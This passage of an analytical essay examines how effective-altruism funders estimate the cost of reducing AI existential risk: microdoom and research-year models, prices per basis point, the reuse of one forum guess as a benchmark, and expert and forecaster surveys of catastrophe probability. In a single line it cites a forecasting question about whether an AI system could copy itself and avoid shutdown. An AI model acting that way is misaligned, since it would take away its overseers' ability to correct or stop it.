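Some of the spread is probably due to scale, since an $8 billion project is much bigger than a research grant and one would expect its last billion to do less than its first. But the top-down estimates fill the bottom three rows, so the method probably contributes too. Someone who divides a project into steps and gives each a probability below 1 gets a smaller product with every step they add, and can easily forget that the project may be able to get around a failure at one step. Someone who starts from the whole field is likely to choose a round number like 1% or 10% because it sounds modest, without asking what the few hundred people in the field would have to accomplish to reduce the risk by that much.

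### Research-years and viewer-minutes

Several groups measure a more immediate result instead of guessing at risk. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, commissioned models of programmes that bring people into safety research. The models use quality-adjusted research years (QARYs), which are years of research weighted for factors such as the researcher's ability. A programme's benefit is the expected number of QARYs with the programme minus the expected number without it. The modellers considered using basis points of risk reduction but decided that converting research into lower risk would require assumptions that were too strong.

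Their results for programmes aimed at professionals vary widely. A contest to detect hidden backdoors in AI systems cost $65,000 and produced 26 QARYs, or about 400 per $1 million. A workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, cost $110,000 and produced 360, or 3,300 per $1 million. A social event at the same conference cost $5,200 and produced 150, or 29,000 per $1 million.

The social event therefore bought research at $35 per year of work, but the $5,200 covered only the evening, and somebody else has to pay for the research. At $100,000 a year, 150 years of work cost $15 million. Society loses nothing if the researchers would otherwise have earned similar salaries in jobs of no value to anyone, but a donor with a fixed budget for AI safety may well have to find the $15 million too. Combining these results with the microdoom models can be badly misleading. At 16 microdooms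 for a 20-year career, 150 years of research avert 120 microdooms, so a $5,200 party would lower the risk of existential catastrophe by more than a basis point, which the Center's modellers did not claim.

The inputs for student programmes are even weaker. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* covers the Atlas Fellowship, an undergraduate course, a university group and research stipends. Most of its assumptions came second-hand "following a short moment of thought", and staff then adjusted them for consistency. The modellers had not discussed the values for the Atlas Fellowship with its main organisers.

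Abramovitch and Austin (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, wanted to begin a "GiveWell for AI safety" and chose online video first because the data were easy to get. They multiply the minutes people spent watching by three factors: the importance of the audience, where an average person counts as 1; how well the video conveys its message, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber; and how closely the message matches what the evaluator wants people to hear, on a scale from −1 to 1. They then divide the result by the cost, including the value of unpaid time.

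Good channels achieve 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Paying people the average global wage to watch would buy about 10 minutes per dollar, and promoting existing videos on YouTube about 8. These two comparisons use unadjusted minutes and leave out the cost of making a video, but they give some idea of what counts as good value. The channel figures are averages, not marginal ones.

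One creator, Michaël Trazzi, replied that their figure of 18 minutes per dollar for his short videos was far too low and should be 389. He said they had underestimated his viewing time by an order of magnitude and put his costs at $24,000, when he had worked only four weeks on an $8,000 budget. Abramovitch accepted corrections to the viewing data but not to the cost, which he thought should be $26,000 because Trazzi's unpaid weeks should count. With Trazzi's viewing time and Abramovitch's cost, the figure is about 120 minutes per dollar. Even with public raw data, the first estimate was wrong by a factor of seven or more, and the dispute over unpaid time accounts for a further factor of three.

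*Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* objects instead that viewer-minutes are the wrong measure if what matters is whether people act. Three people told Abramovitch that they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos, and he and Austin put the total cost of the channel at about $1 million. At 16 microdooms each, three careers would remove nearly half a basis point of risk, at a cost of about $2 million per basis point. This estimate leaves out the three people's salaries and anyone Abramovitch did not ask. It also assumes that none of the three would have entered the field without Miles.

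### Work that would have happened anyway

Most top-down estimates make that last assumption. The microdoom models compare a field of 350 people with a field of 351, but a person who takes a job usually takes it instead of another applicant. If there is a 60% chance that someone equally good would have filled the post, and that person now does nothing useful for safety, an estimate of 16 microdooms falls to 6.4. The discount is smaller if the rejected applicant finds other safety work. Some people in the field argue that replacement is a minor problem because the field has so much room to grow. This argument is more convincing when money is plentiful than when applicants are competing for a few funded posts.

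Researchers outside the dedicated field also do much safety work. One count, which uses a language model to sort papers by title and abstract, found nine AI safety papers for 2019, five of them backed by a known safety organisation or funder, and 954 for 2026, 150 of them with such backing. The count is rough because the subject's boundaries are unclear, but it suggests that most of the growth does not depend on the donors who use these estimates. It also suggests that 1,100 is too low a headcount for the logarithmic model. With 10,000 people, the top of NunoSempere's range, the next person averts 1.7 microdooms.

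Credit can also be counted more than once. Suppose a donor pays for a programme that trains a researcher, and a laboratory then employs her. If her work depended on the donor, the programme and the laboratory, each can truthfully say that it would not have happened without them. Each may then claim the full 16 microdooms, for a total of 48. Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit for a joint result, would give each a third if all three were equally necessary. NunoSempere thinks real Shapley values are impossible to calculate here, but recommends reducing an estimate roughly in proportion to the number of people whose help was needed.

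Organisations have reasons not to make these deductions about themselves. SoGive asked longtermist charities how much risk they were removing, and warned in *Thresholds 1 what does good look like for longtermism* that the answers were likely to be biased.

### Work that raises the risk

A grant can also make a catastrophe more likely. If a project that works lowers the risk by R, with a chance g that the effect is good, and a bad effect is h times as large as a good one, the expected reduction is

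R × [g − (1 − g) × h].

With Rethink Priorities' defaults, the bracket is 0.61. If a bad effect were as large as a good one, it would be 0.4, and the project would break even at a g of 50%. In the companion analysis, two of the hypothetical projects differ only in their chance of doing harm if they have any effect, which is 10% for one and 45% for the other. The higher chance of harm lowers the expected reduction in risk from 1.6 basis points per $1 billion to 0.8.

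The same formula applies to the whole field. In the earlier example, a basis point cost $50 million. If there is a 30% chance that the field has added 0.2 percentage points of risk instead of removing that much, the cost rises to $125 million per basis point.

NunoSempere gives a reason to take seriously the possibility that work meant to reduce AI risk could increase it. The rationality community, a movement closely tied to early work on AI risk, helped create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and their success attracted imitators who cared less about safety. Ambitious people may also take warnings that AI will be very powerful as a reason to build it. Other critics worry that safety research reassures decision-makers more than it should.

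A donor could respond by funding only work that seems unlikely to do harm, such as interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. This would not stop a growing safety field from drawing attention to how powerful AI may become. NunoSempere also considers the reply that AI already has everyone's attention, so more publicity now changes little, whatever damage it did in the past. If so, a calculation about the next grant could reasonably leave out the past harm. But the field's average effect so far would then be a poor guide to the next grant's effect, and a top-down estimate relies almost entirely on that average.

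## What funders would pay for one basis point

A funder with an estimate of how much risk a grant removes still has to decide whether the price is acceptable. NunoSempere points out that a dollar figure for a basis point can mean three different things, and suspects that people have often confused them.

The price of a basis point can mean three things. The first is what the reduction is worth, or what people would pay for it if they had no cheaper way to get it. NunoSempere would value a year of life at $50,000 to $100,000 or more. At that rate, the 800,000 present lives in a basis point are worth at least $1.6 trillion if each person has 40 years left. The second is the break-even price, at which reducing risk does as much good as spending the same money on global health. For a donor who counts only people now alive, this is the $4 billion calculated earlier. The third is the going price,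 which is what a funder pays for a basis point by buying the cheapest reductions available. NunoSempere's median for technical safety research was about $27 million.

NunoSempere once estimated that good headphones were worth $6,000 to $100,000 in productivity and mental health, and would have paid $6,000 for a pair if there had been no alternative. But excellent headphones cost less than $500, so paying $6,000 would have been a mistake.

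Suppose a project costs $10 million and removes one microdoom, which is a hundredth of a basis point. At the break-even price, that reduction is worth $40 million, four times the project's cost, and its managers could truthfully tell donors so. But at $27 million per basis point, a funder could have bought the same reduction for $270,000, or removed about 37 microdooms with the $10 million. The project is more cost-effective than malaria nets but still a poor use of money meant for reducing existential risk.

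The break-even price matters to a donor choosing between causes. How much others have already spent can affect whether the going price is below it. A commenter on *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* recalled an estimate that AI safety work saves the lives of people alive today more cheaply than GiveWell's charities, but only for about the first $3 billion spent.

Only a funder with unlimited money should keep buying basis points of risk reduction until the next one costs as much as it is worth. In 2021, a common estimate of all the money committed to effective altruism was about $50 billion, which would buy 12.5 basis points at the break-even price of $4 billion each.

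### Figures from a forum discussion

In November 2021, the researcher Linch Zhang asked on the Effective Altruism Forum how much of the movement's money it would be rational to spend to reduce existential risk by one basis point. He wanted the number to help him choose research topics. The philosopher Toby Ord had put the risk from asteroids this century at about one in a million, or one microdoom. If a basis point is worth $100 million to $1 billion to a funder, eliminating that risk is worth only $1 million to $10 million, and most asteroid projects cost too much to consider.

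That range was Zhang's own answer. He was comfortable with funding work at $100 million per basis point if the estimate of its effect was solid. At $300 million, he leaned towards funding only if the grant was urgent. At $1 billion, he leaned slightly against, though he would still pay for research and early-stage work in case more money arrived later. He was opposed to funding at far above $10 billion.

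When asked how he had reached these numbers, he said he knew of a project that people had gone from rejecting to supporting within a few years, although they had learned little new about it. He inferred that its price was probably close to the most funders would accept, and worked backwards from it to the $100 million. The higher figures allowed for growth in the movement's funds and for the possibility that he was too optimistic about the project. His range therefore depends on what some funders had come to accept and on his own guess at what one project would achieve. Readers cannot check either, because he declined to identify the project when another participant asked.

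Another respondent gave a "very rough gut estimate" of $1 billion. He thought the movement was already funding much cheaper reductions in risk but saw little hope of expanding them without losing most of their cost-effectiveness. The figure seemed reasonable to him because money was plentiful compared with good projects.

William Kiely said openly that he was using a wrong method. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, had said he expected the Long-Term Future Fund to be perhaps 10 to 100 times as cost-effective as a global health fund. Kiely assumed that this was right, that global health grants save a life for $4,250, and that the Long-Term Future Fund does good only by saving present people from extinction. The cost of a basis point must then lie between

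$4,250 × 800,000 / 100 = $34 million and $4,250 × 800,000 / 10 = $340 million.

A donor can't use this result to test whether the fund beats malaria nets, because the calculation assumes that it does. If Todd's multiple already included the value of future generations, the true cost would be higher.

Simon Skade asked how likely an existential catastrophe in the next century would be if the movement lost some of its money. He assumed the movement had $50 billion and guessed the risk would be 10% if it lost nothing. The last column follows from his other guesses.

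| Money lost | Risk over the next century | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 10.13% | $154 million |
| $5 billion | 10.35% | $143 million |
| $10 billion | 10.8% | $125 million |
| $20 billion | 12% | $100 million |
| $50 billion | 17% | $71 million |

Skade answered with the first row because the movement would cut its least valuable projects first, so a new grant has to beat the price of those projects. His answer is about twice the average cost in the last row. He tried to estimate the going price directly, but he had to guess the difference between a 10% risk and a 10.13% risk, and few people have intuitions that precise.

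Zach Stein-Perlman's answer shows how much the wording of the question can matter. He first asked himself how much well-directed funding he felt comfortable saying could buy a basis point, and answered $50 million. He then imagined taking $100 million away from organisations that work on the long-term future in exchange for one basis point, and found he would refuse. Asking the question this way lowered his figure to $25 million, and he suspected that other people's answers were too high for the same reason.

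### Open Philanthropy's last dollar

Zhang was puzzled by a much higher number from Open Philanthropy, by far the largest funder in the field. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst there, estimated $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion per basis point, in a January 2021 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast (*Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*).

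It came from Open Philanthropy's "last dollar project." If returns diminish, the last dollar a funder gives away should do the least good. A dollar given today leaves one less to give at the end, so the funder should support everything that does more good per dollar than the last dollar would, and save the rest of its money. To apply this rule, the funder needs to know roughly how much good its last dollar will do.

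Cotra's colleagues in global health had an easy minimum standard for effectiveness in GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to very poor people. So many people are equally poor that it could absorb all of Open Philanthropy's money without becoming much less effective. Cotra looked for a similar standard for donors who care most about the long-term future. She ruled out AI safety because the field was so small that she was unsure there would be anyone to give the money to. She chose research to speed up the response to new pathogens, including vaccines that work against whole families of viruses and tools for detecting an outbreak on site. She thought large spending might cut the time between a virus appearing and the first treatments from several months or a year to a few weeks.

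Her model assumes that humanity will develop this ability eventually and that funding only brings it forward. The risk removed is then

years gained × yearly existential risk from pathogens × share of that risk the technology would prevent.

As an illustration, if the yearly risk is 0.02% and the technology would prevent half of it, having it in 2040 instead of 2041 would remove one basis point of risk. At Cotra's figure, the expected cost of gaining that year would be $20 billion.

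Cotra wanted a minimum estimate of how much good the money could do, so $20 billion is the most Open Philanthropy need ever pay per basis point. She expected to find better options and thought AI risk reduction was probably one of them. Her estimate doesn't settle whether $1 billion is a good price. Zhang remarked that a funder needs an upper limit on how much good its last dollar could do to judge that. NunoSempere adds that someone may prefer spending $20 billion on a basis point to spending it on global health, and still expect to find a basis point for much less. That preference requires counting future people, because $20 billion per basis point is $25,000 per present life, about five times the cost of saving a life with malaria nets.

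The right price also depends on how long the money has to last. Cotra expected the best opportunities to reduce AI risk to come five to ten years before transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her median date for it was between 2050 and 2060. A funder who expects it much sooner has less time to spend the same money and should accept a higher price now.

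### Limits on a reasonable price

NunoSempere tried to replace gut feelings with limits calculated from totals. The lower limit is all the money available for reducing existential risk divided by all the risk there is to remove. Suppose funders have B dollars, face R basis points of risk and buy the cheapest reductions first. If every basis point cost less than B/R, they could remove the entire risk and have money left over. So if they run out of money, the most expensive basis point they bought must have cost at least B/R. They should therefore fund any reduction that costs less than B/R per basis point.

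NunoSempere put B at $3 billion to $15 billion, because Open Philanthropy had about $10 billion and would not spend all of it on existential risk, while other funders might appear. The risk, from all causes over roughly a century, was 7% to 30%. The geometric midpoints of these ranges are $6.7 billion and 14.5%, or 1,450 basis points, which gives

$6.7 billion / 1,450 ≈ $4.6 million per basis point.

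NunoSempere's simulation gave a mean of $5.4 million per basis point, with a range of $1.5 million to $13.2 million. The argument assumes that the money has no better use and that a shortage of money is holding the work back, which NunoSempere admits may be false. The result rises in proportion to the funds. One of Zhang's friends used the same method, adjusted for the gap between average and marginal projects, and got figures only slightly below Zhang's. Dividing $50 billion by Ord's one in six chance of existential catastrophe this century, or about 1,667 basis points, gives $30 million per basis point before any such adjustment.

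The upper limit comes from the largest effort humanity could plausibly make against a threat such as AI, a pandemic or nuclear war. NunoSempere imagines a "mega Manhattan project" that employs 10 million to 100 million people at $20,000 to $200,000 a year for 5 to 50 years and brings the risk from 100% to zero. With the geometric midpoint of each range,

32 million people × $63,000 × 16 years ≈ $32 trillion,

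or about $3.2 billion for each of the 10,000 basis points. NunoSempere reports about $3 billion, with a range of $400 million to $23 billion. If a project costs more than this per basis point, its approach could not eliminate the risk even if the whole world adopted it at the same price.

Of the two headline numbers, $5.4 million is a mean and $3 billion is a median. The medians are $4.2 million and $3.2 billion, and the means are $5.4 million and $6.6 billion.

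NunoSempere recommends enthusiastically funding anything below the lower limit and rejecting anything above the upper one. Since the upper median is about 750 times the lower, most of the figures given earlier fall between them, including Zhang's entire range and the other forum estimates of the going price. Cotra's $20 billion and the $10 billion per basis point implied by Greaves and MacAskill's low inputs exceed the upper limit, but both rest on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The argument for the upper limit is also weaker than the argument for the lower one. NunoSempere concedes that a small group that cares more about the future could reasonably pay more than humanity as a whole would, and treats a price above the limit as a warning sign of gross inefficiency.

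### How one guess became a benchmark

In September 2022 Zhang added a note to his answer, calling his figures off-the-cuff and "very not robust" and saying there were good arguments for going higher or lower. He did not think it crazy for people short of time to defer to them, and was somewhat reassured that others had independently reached similar numbers. But he worried that too many later writings and large decisions would rely on them and produce an information cascade, in which people adopt a number because others have, so their agreement adds no evidence.

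Thomas Kwa put prices on a wide range of things in effective altruism in an unpublished document, and according to NunoSempere he derived them by working backwards from Zhang's estimate. Vasco Grilo collected the thresholds of six people or organisations to help judge whether a climate fund was a good way to reduce existential risk. In basis points per $1 billion, the thresholds were 0.05, 1, 1, 3.33, 6 and 10. The median, 2.17, is the average of the middle two values, 1 and 3.33, and equals about $460 million per basis point. The 3.33 was Zhang's estimate of $300 million per basis point, while the 1 was both one respondent's gut estimate and the midpoint of another's very wide range.

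Grilo concluded that the climate fund, at 0.64, was not among the best options. A reader objected that the thresholds did not all measure the same thing, since the forum respondents had described what was worth funding at the time and the 0.05 was for Open Philanthropy's last dollar. Dropping the 0.05 would have raised the median to 3.33, a figure that came only from Zhang.

*Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* later used the median to calculate lives per dollar. It multiplies a risk reduction of 2.17 basis points per $1 billion by 1.4 × 10⁵² future lives to get 3 × 10³⁹ lives per dollar. The calculation illustrates a claim that the essay goes on to question, but it still treats the smallest risk reduction a funder would accept for its money as an estimate of what the money achieves. A funder may be willing to pay $460 million for a basis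 point even if nobody can deliver one at that price.

SoGive meanwhile needed a standard for judging charities that focus on the long-term future. Ericson (2023), in *Thresholds #1*, reprinted Zhang's warning in full, extended Grilo's table, and proposed its new median, $1 billion (£750 million) per basis point, as a tentative "SoGive Longtermist Gold Standard". The forum's figures tended to be lower than SoGive's break-even price, which started at £4 billion, and Ericson guessed that respondents had marked their estimates down for uncertainty. A simpler explanation is that most were estimating the going price. The table also included NunoSempere's answers from 2021, which ran from $99 billion to thousands of trillions and were based on the value of present and future lives. NunoSempere had said in the original discussion that these were upper bounds, since one could probably buy the reduction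 for much less.

People also used the collected figures to check whether new estimates were plausible. One reader calculated that a model of the benefit of influencing powerful institutions implied about one basis point per $1 billion, and noted that this was within the collected range. One of the modellers replied that the correct figure was 100 basis points per $1 billion, and the reader then called the model quite optimistic. That may be true, but the collected figures are weak evidence for it, because several were guesses by people who could read one another's answers.

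Agreement between dependent guesses is worth much less than it looks. If n guesses each have an error with variance σ², and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

If the six guesses are independent, the correlation ρ is zero and the average's typical error is 41% of a single guess's. If ρ is 0.8, the average's error is 91% of a single guess's, so the other five guesses add little. Nobody knows the correlation among the forum figures, but the respondents belonged to the same movement, held similar beliefs about its funds and best projects, and answered publicly after the person asking had posted his own numbers.

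Each reuse was reasonable on its own, because Kwa, Grilo and Ericson needed a number and found no better one. Ericson also said plainly that the figures were too weak for the most important decisions. But a reader who sees "2.17" or a "Gold Standard" can't tell that much of it comes from one man's impression of a project he wouldn't name. Ericson recommended a survey of funders, charities and experts. NunoSempere suggested a Delphi exercise, which would at least reduce the copying because participants write down their own estimates and reasons before seeing anyone else's, and then revise them.

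## How well the probability of an AI catastrophe is known

Every bottom-up estimate needs a probability of AI catastrophe. Researchers have asked hundreds of forecasters and thousands of AI specialists for this probability, whereas the estimated cost of reducing the risk by one basis point is based on a few people's guesses. The median answers for the probability range from about 0.1% to 25%.

### Forecasters and AI experts

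The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were experts on a particular danger, such as AI or nuclear war, or superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The institute reported in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave 1%.

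The median estimate of the probability of extinction caused by AI was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. People within each group disagreed more than the two medians did. A quarter of the AI experts said 0.25% or less, and another quarter said 12% or more. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of all answers ranged from less than one in a million to 37%. Participants could earn money by persuading others, but few changed their minds.

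One possible explanation was that they had not spent long enough on the arguments. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by bringing 22 people together for eight weeks in spring 2023. The 11 "concerned" participants were experts whom Open Philanthropy staff and others in effective altruism had suggested. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. Both groups estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

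The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The final medians differ by a factor of 167, but this exaggerates how far apart informed people typically are, because the organisers chose the groups for their disagreement. Six people in the concerned group lowered their estimates, and three of them cited the attention AI risk had received since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023.

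The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well. They agreed that AI would probably surpass humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, giving median probabilities of 88% and 90%. They disagreed about what would happen next and how fast. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Sceptics also doubted that AI systems would often develop goals that lead to extinction, thought it would remain difficult to kill everyone, and had more faith in society's response.

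The medians were much closer, at 40% and 30%, for the next thousand years and a wider set of disasters that included losing half the population. This agreement is of limited use to a donor, because a grant made today probably does little to reduce a danger that is centuries away.

Participants also looked for questions whose answers would bring the groups' views closer together. One of the best was whether, by 2030, evaluators such as METR would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

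### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project, has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the results of the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers took part. Of these, 1,321 answered a question about how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no time limit. Their median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

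AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, it invited 19,874 researchers, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580. The median for the same question doubled to 10%, while the mean rose only to 18.3%. The doubling probably overstates the change in opinion. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents answered 10% or more, so the median would have been below 10% if two in every hundred had answered 5% instead.

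A donor who considers every respondent equally likely to be right should use the mean, because an expected value averages over probabilities. But nine out of ten invited researchers did not reply. If their answers would have averaged 2%, the mean for everyone invited would be about 3.6%. AI Impacts argues in its *FAQ* that people underrate the survey's methods because of misunderstandings. The survey probably also under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues.

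Groups that people join because they already worry about AI give much higher answers. Before a February 2026 summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety, 59 attendees gave a median of 25%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer from an audience at Harvard was in the 40–60% band.

| Who answered | When | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
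| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Sceptics in the follow-up | 2023 | Extinction or lasting collapse from AI by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Concerned group in the follow-up | 2023 | Extinction or lasting collapse from AI by 2100 | 20% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI, no date | 5% |
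| AI researchers | 2024 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI, no date | 10% |
| Summit attendees | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |

### How far the wording moves the answers

Some of these differences come from how the questions defined the outcome. If humanity permanently lost control of its future but billions of people survived, that would count in the AI Impacts surveys but not as extinction in the tournament. Other studies use "catastrophe" for much smaller events. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years, but $100 billion in financial losses was enough to count as catastrophic.

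Answers can also differ widely between questions that seem nearly identical. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, but an even chance of automating every occupation only by 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the gap was even larger in the 2023 survey, at more than 69 years.

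Readers can misunderstand a question too. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a newer panel of experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had most closely matched a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as the probability of that scenario. An expert who thought rapid progress very unlikely could still have expected 23% of the panel to choose it. The institute corrected its report after readers objected, according to *Introducing LEAP*.

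The largest effect comes from the tournament's companion survey of 912 college graduates. Asked for a percentage, they gave a median of 2% for extinction from AI by 2100. In a follow-up, the institute asked people from the same sample to complete "1 in X" after showing them ten examples, including a coin toss (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Their median was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. For the 8 billion people now alive, this reduces the expected number of deaths from 160 million to 267.

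The examples may have caused much of the drop, since seeing several very small probabilities could lower answers in any format. An experiment would have to vary the format and the examples separately to show how much each contributed. An institute staff member expected a smaller effect on experts, most of whom already had views, and on superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but even a thousandth of the effect on the public would change an expert's answer 600-fold.

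### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not act on any of these probability estimates. They say a government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification. A forecaster could base one on past cases, a theory, or a record of good forecasts, but Narayanan and Kapoor think all three fail for AI extinction.

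Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of a reference class of similar drivers, and choosing a different class might change the estimate by 20%. For human extinction from AI, people have proposed reference classes such as the extinction of animal species and the Industrial Revolution, but neither provides much evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Theory can make up for missing cases when the system is physical. Scientists can work out how often huge asteroids hit the Earth from thousands of small impacts and the relation between size and frequency, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and governance.

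Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record can't show whether they habitually overestimate tiny risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same, except that they give 1% whenever the true probability is lower. They calculate that it would take around 100 million forecasts from each to be 95% sure that the first scored higher on the logarithmic score, a standard rule that rewards giving a high probability to what happens.

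Their number is so large because the two forecast different events, and luck in the events they get swamps the difference in skill. If both forecast the same events, roughly 100,000 would be enough, and only the 1,000 or so with a true probability below 1% would matter. Catching someone who gives 1% to one-in-a-million events is easier still. If the events are independent and each really had a 1% chance, the probability that none of 300 would happen is

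0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

Researchers can measure skill at judging small probabilities if they ask enough questions. But a good record on 300 unlikely events in finance or the weather would not show that someone can judge the probability of extinction from AI, for which the lack of a reference class is still a serious problem.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to enter AI safety or take up forecasting. They set aside reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict AI. A donor choosing between grants has no such reason to ignore underestimation. The essay accepts that forecasts may help private decision-makers, so its argument about legitimacy does not apply to most of the people who make cost-effectiveness estimates, though its argument about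 evidence does.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that everyone who takes a position on AI has a model of the risk, whether or not they state it. Hickman worked at Metaculus, a forecasting website, and had earlier helped write the follow-up study. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and Hickman asks by how much. One of their readers similarly argued that when the forecasts are unreliable, a policy should also do well if the risk turns out to be high. These replies show that people who avoid numbers still have to judge the risk, but they give no reason to think that the published numbers are accurate.

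### What the first scores show

Hickman also argues that forecasters can earn or lose trust on questions about AI that resolve sooner. If someone is repeatedly surprised by how fast AI improves, others have less reason to believe them when they say it is all hype. The tournament's early results allow a first test, since 38 of the 172 questions had known answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

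Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which experts had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. Across that question and three on AI benchmarks, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. Across all 38 questions, which also covered energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither did better than a simple rule that extended current trends.

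Participants' accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risk, so the scores do not favour either side. The four AI results are also weaker evidence than four independent tests would be, because faster general progress would explain all of them. They do weaken the case of sceptics who rely on AI advancing slowly, but not the case of sceptics who expect powerful AI soon and think people will keep it under control.

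The median of many forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor had doubted that averaging would help with AI risk, since forecasters may share the same biases. The forecasters evidently did share a bias on the AI questions, but it led them to underestimate progress.

### What a hundredfold disagreement does to the cost

If a project costs C dollars and removes a share f of a risk p, then

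cost per basis point = C / (10,000 × p × f).

The cost is inversely proportional to p. Suppose that $1 billion removes one fiftieth of the risk, as in the earliest example, and take p from the two groups in the follow-up study:

| Probability of catastrophe | Basis points removed | Cost per basis point | Cost per present life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | $25 million | $31 |
| 0.12% | 0.24 | $4.2 billion | $5,200 |

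For a donor who counts only people now alive, the break-even price was $4 billion. The project is about 160 times as cost-effective as malaria nets under the concerned group's probability, and slightly less cost-effective than nets under the sceptics'. The two are equally cost-effective at a probability of 0.125%, so a donor who accepts the other inputs and still prefers nets is acting as if the risk were lower than that.

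f would probably change too. Someone who thinks the risk is low because companies and governments will deal with it should expect an extra grant to remove a smaller share, which widens the gap. Top-down estimates do not avoid the disagreement either. A sceptic who puts the remaining risk at 0.12% and accepts that the field has removed 0.2 percentage points must believe that the field has already removed more than 60% of the original risk.

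Averaging the two views favours the higher probability. A donor who is 90% confident in the sceptics and 10% in the concerned group has an overall probability of

0.9 × 0.12% + 0.1 × 20% ≈ 2.1%,

and a cost of about $237 million per basis point, far below break-even. About 95% of that probability comes from the group the donor thinks is probably wrong. If the donor trusted that group only 1%, the cost would be about $1.6 billion. None of the surveys or scores say whether 10% or 1% is the right weight, and some philosophers would keep a set of probabilities instead of choosing one.

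## Assumptions about future risk and population that change the answer

For a donor who counts only people now alive, removing a fixed share of a risk is worth more when the risk is larger. This may not hold for a donor who also counts future people. If humanity faces a high risk of extinction in every century, it probably has a short future, so it loses less by dying out now. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that this effect is strong enough to undermine the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value.

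### If every century is equally dangerous

Thorstad starts from a simple model that he takes from Toby Ord. Every century humanity survives has the same value v, and every century carries the same probability r of extinction. Humanity gets through i centuries with probability (1 − r)ⁱ, so the expected value of the future is

v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + …] = v(1 − r)/r.

If r is 20%, the future is worth four centuries. If r is 0.1%, it is worth 999.

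Now suppose that somebody removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later centuries as they were. The probability of extinction this century falls by f × r. Surviving the century is worth v for the century itself and v(1 − r)/r for everything after it, or v/r in total. The gain is therefore

f × r × v/r = f × v.

If every century has the same existential risk and the same value, the benefit of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Halving a 20% risk is worth exactly as much as halving a 2% risk, and removing all of this century's risk adds only one century's value.

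If AI were the only danger and posed the same risk every century, the large disagreement between the concerned and sceptical forecasters would not matter to this donor. A $1 billion project that removes one fiftieth of this century's risk would add 200 million lives, at 10 billion lives per century, whether that risk was 20% or 0.12%. However, averting one basis point of risk would save more lives if the risk were lower, contrary to what most people expect. It would save 5 million lives at 20% per century and more than 800 million at 0.12%.

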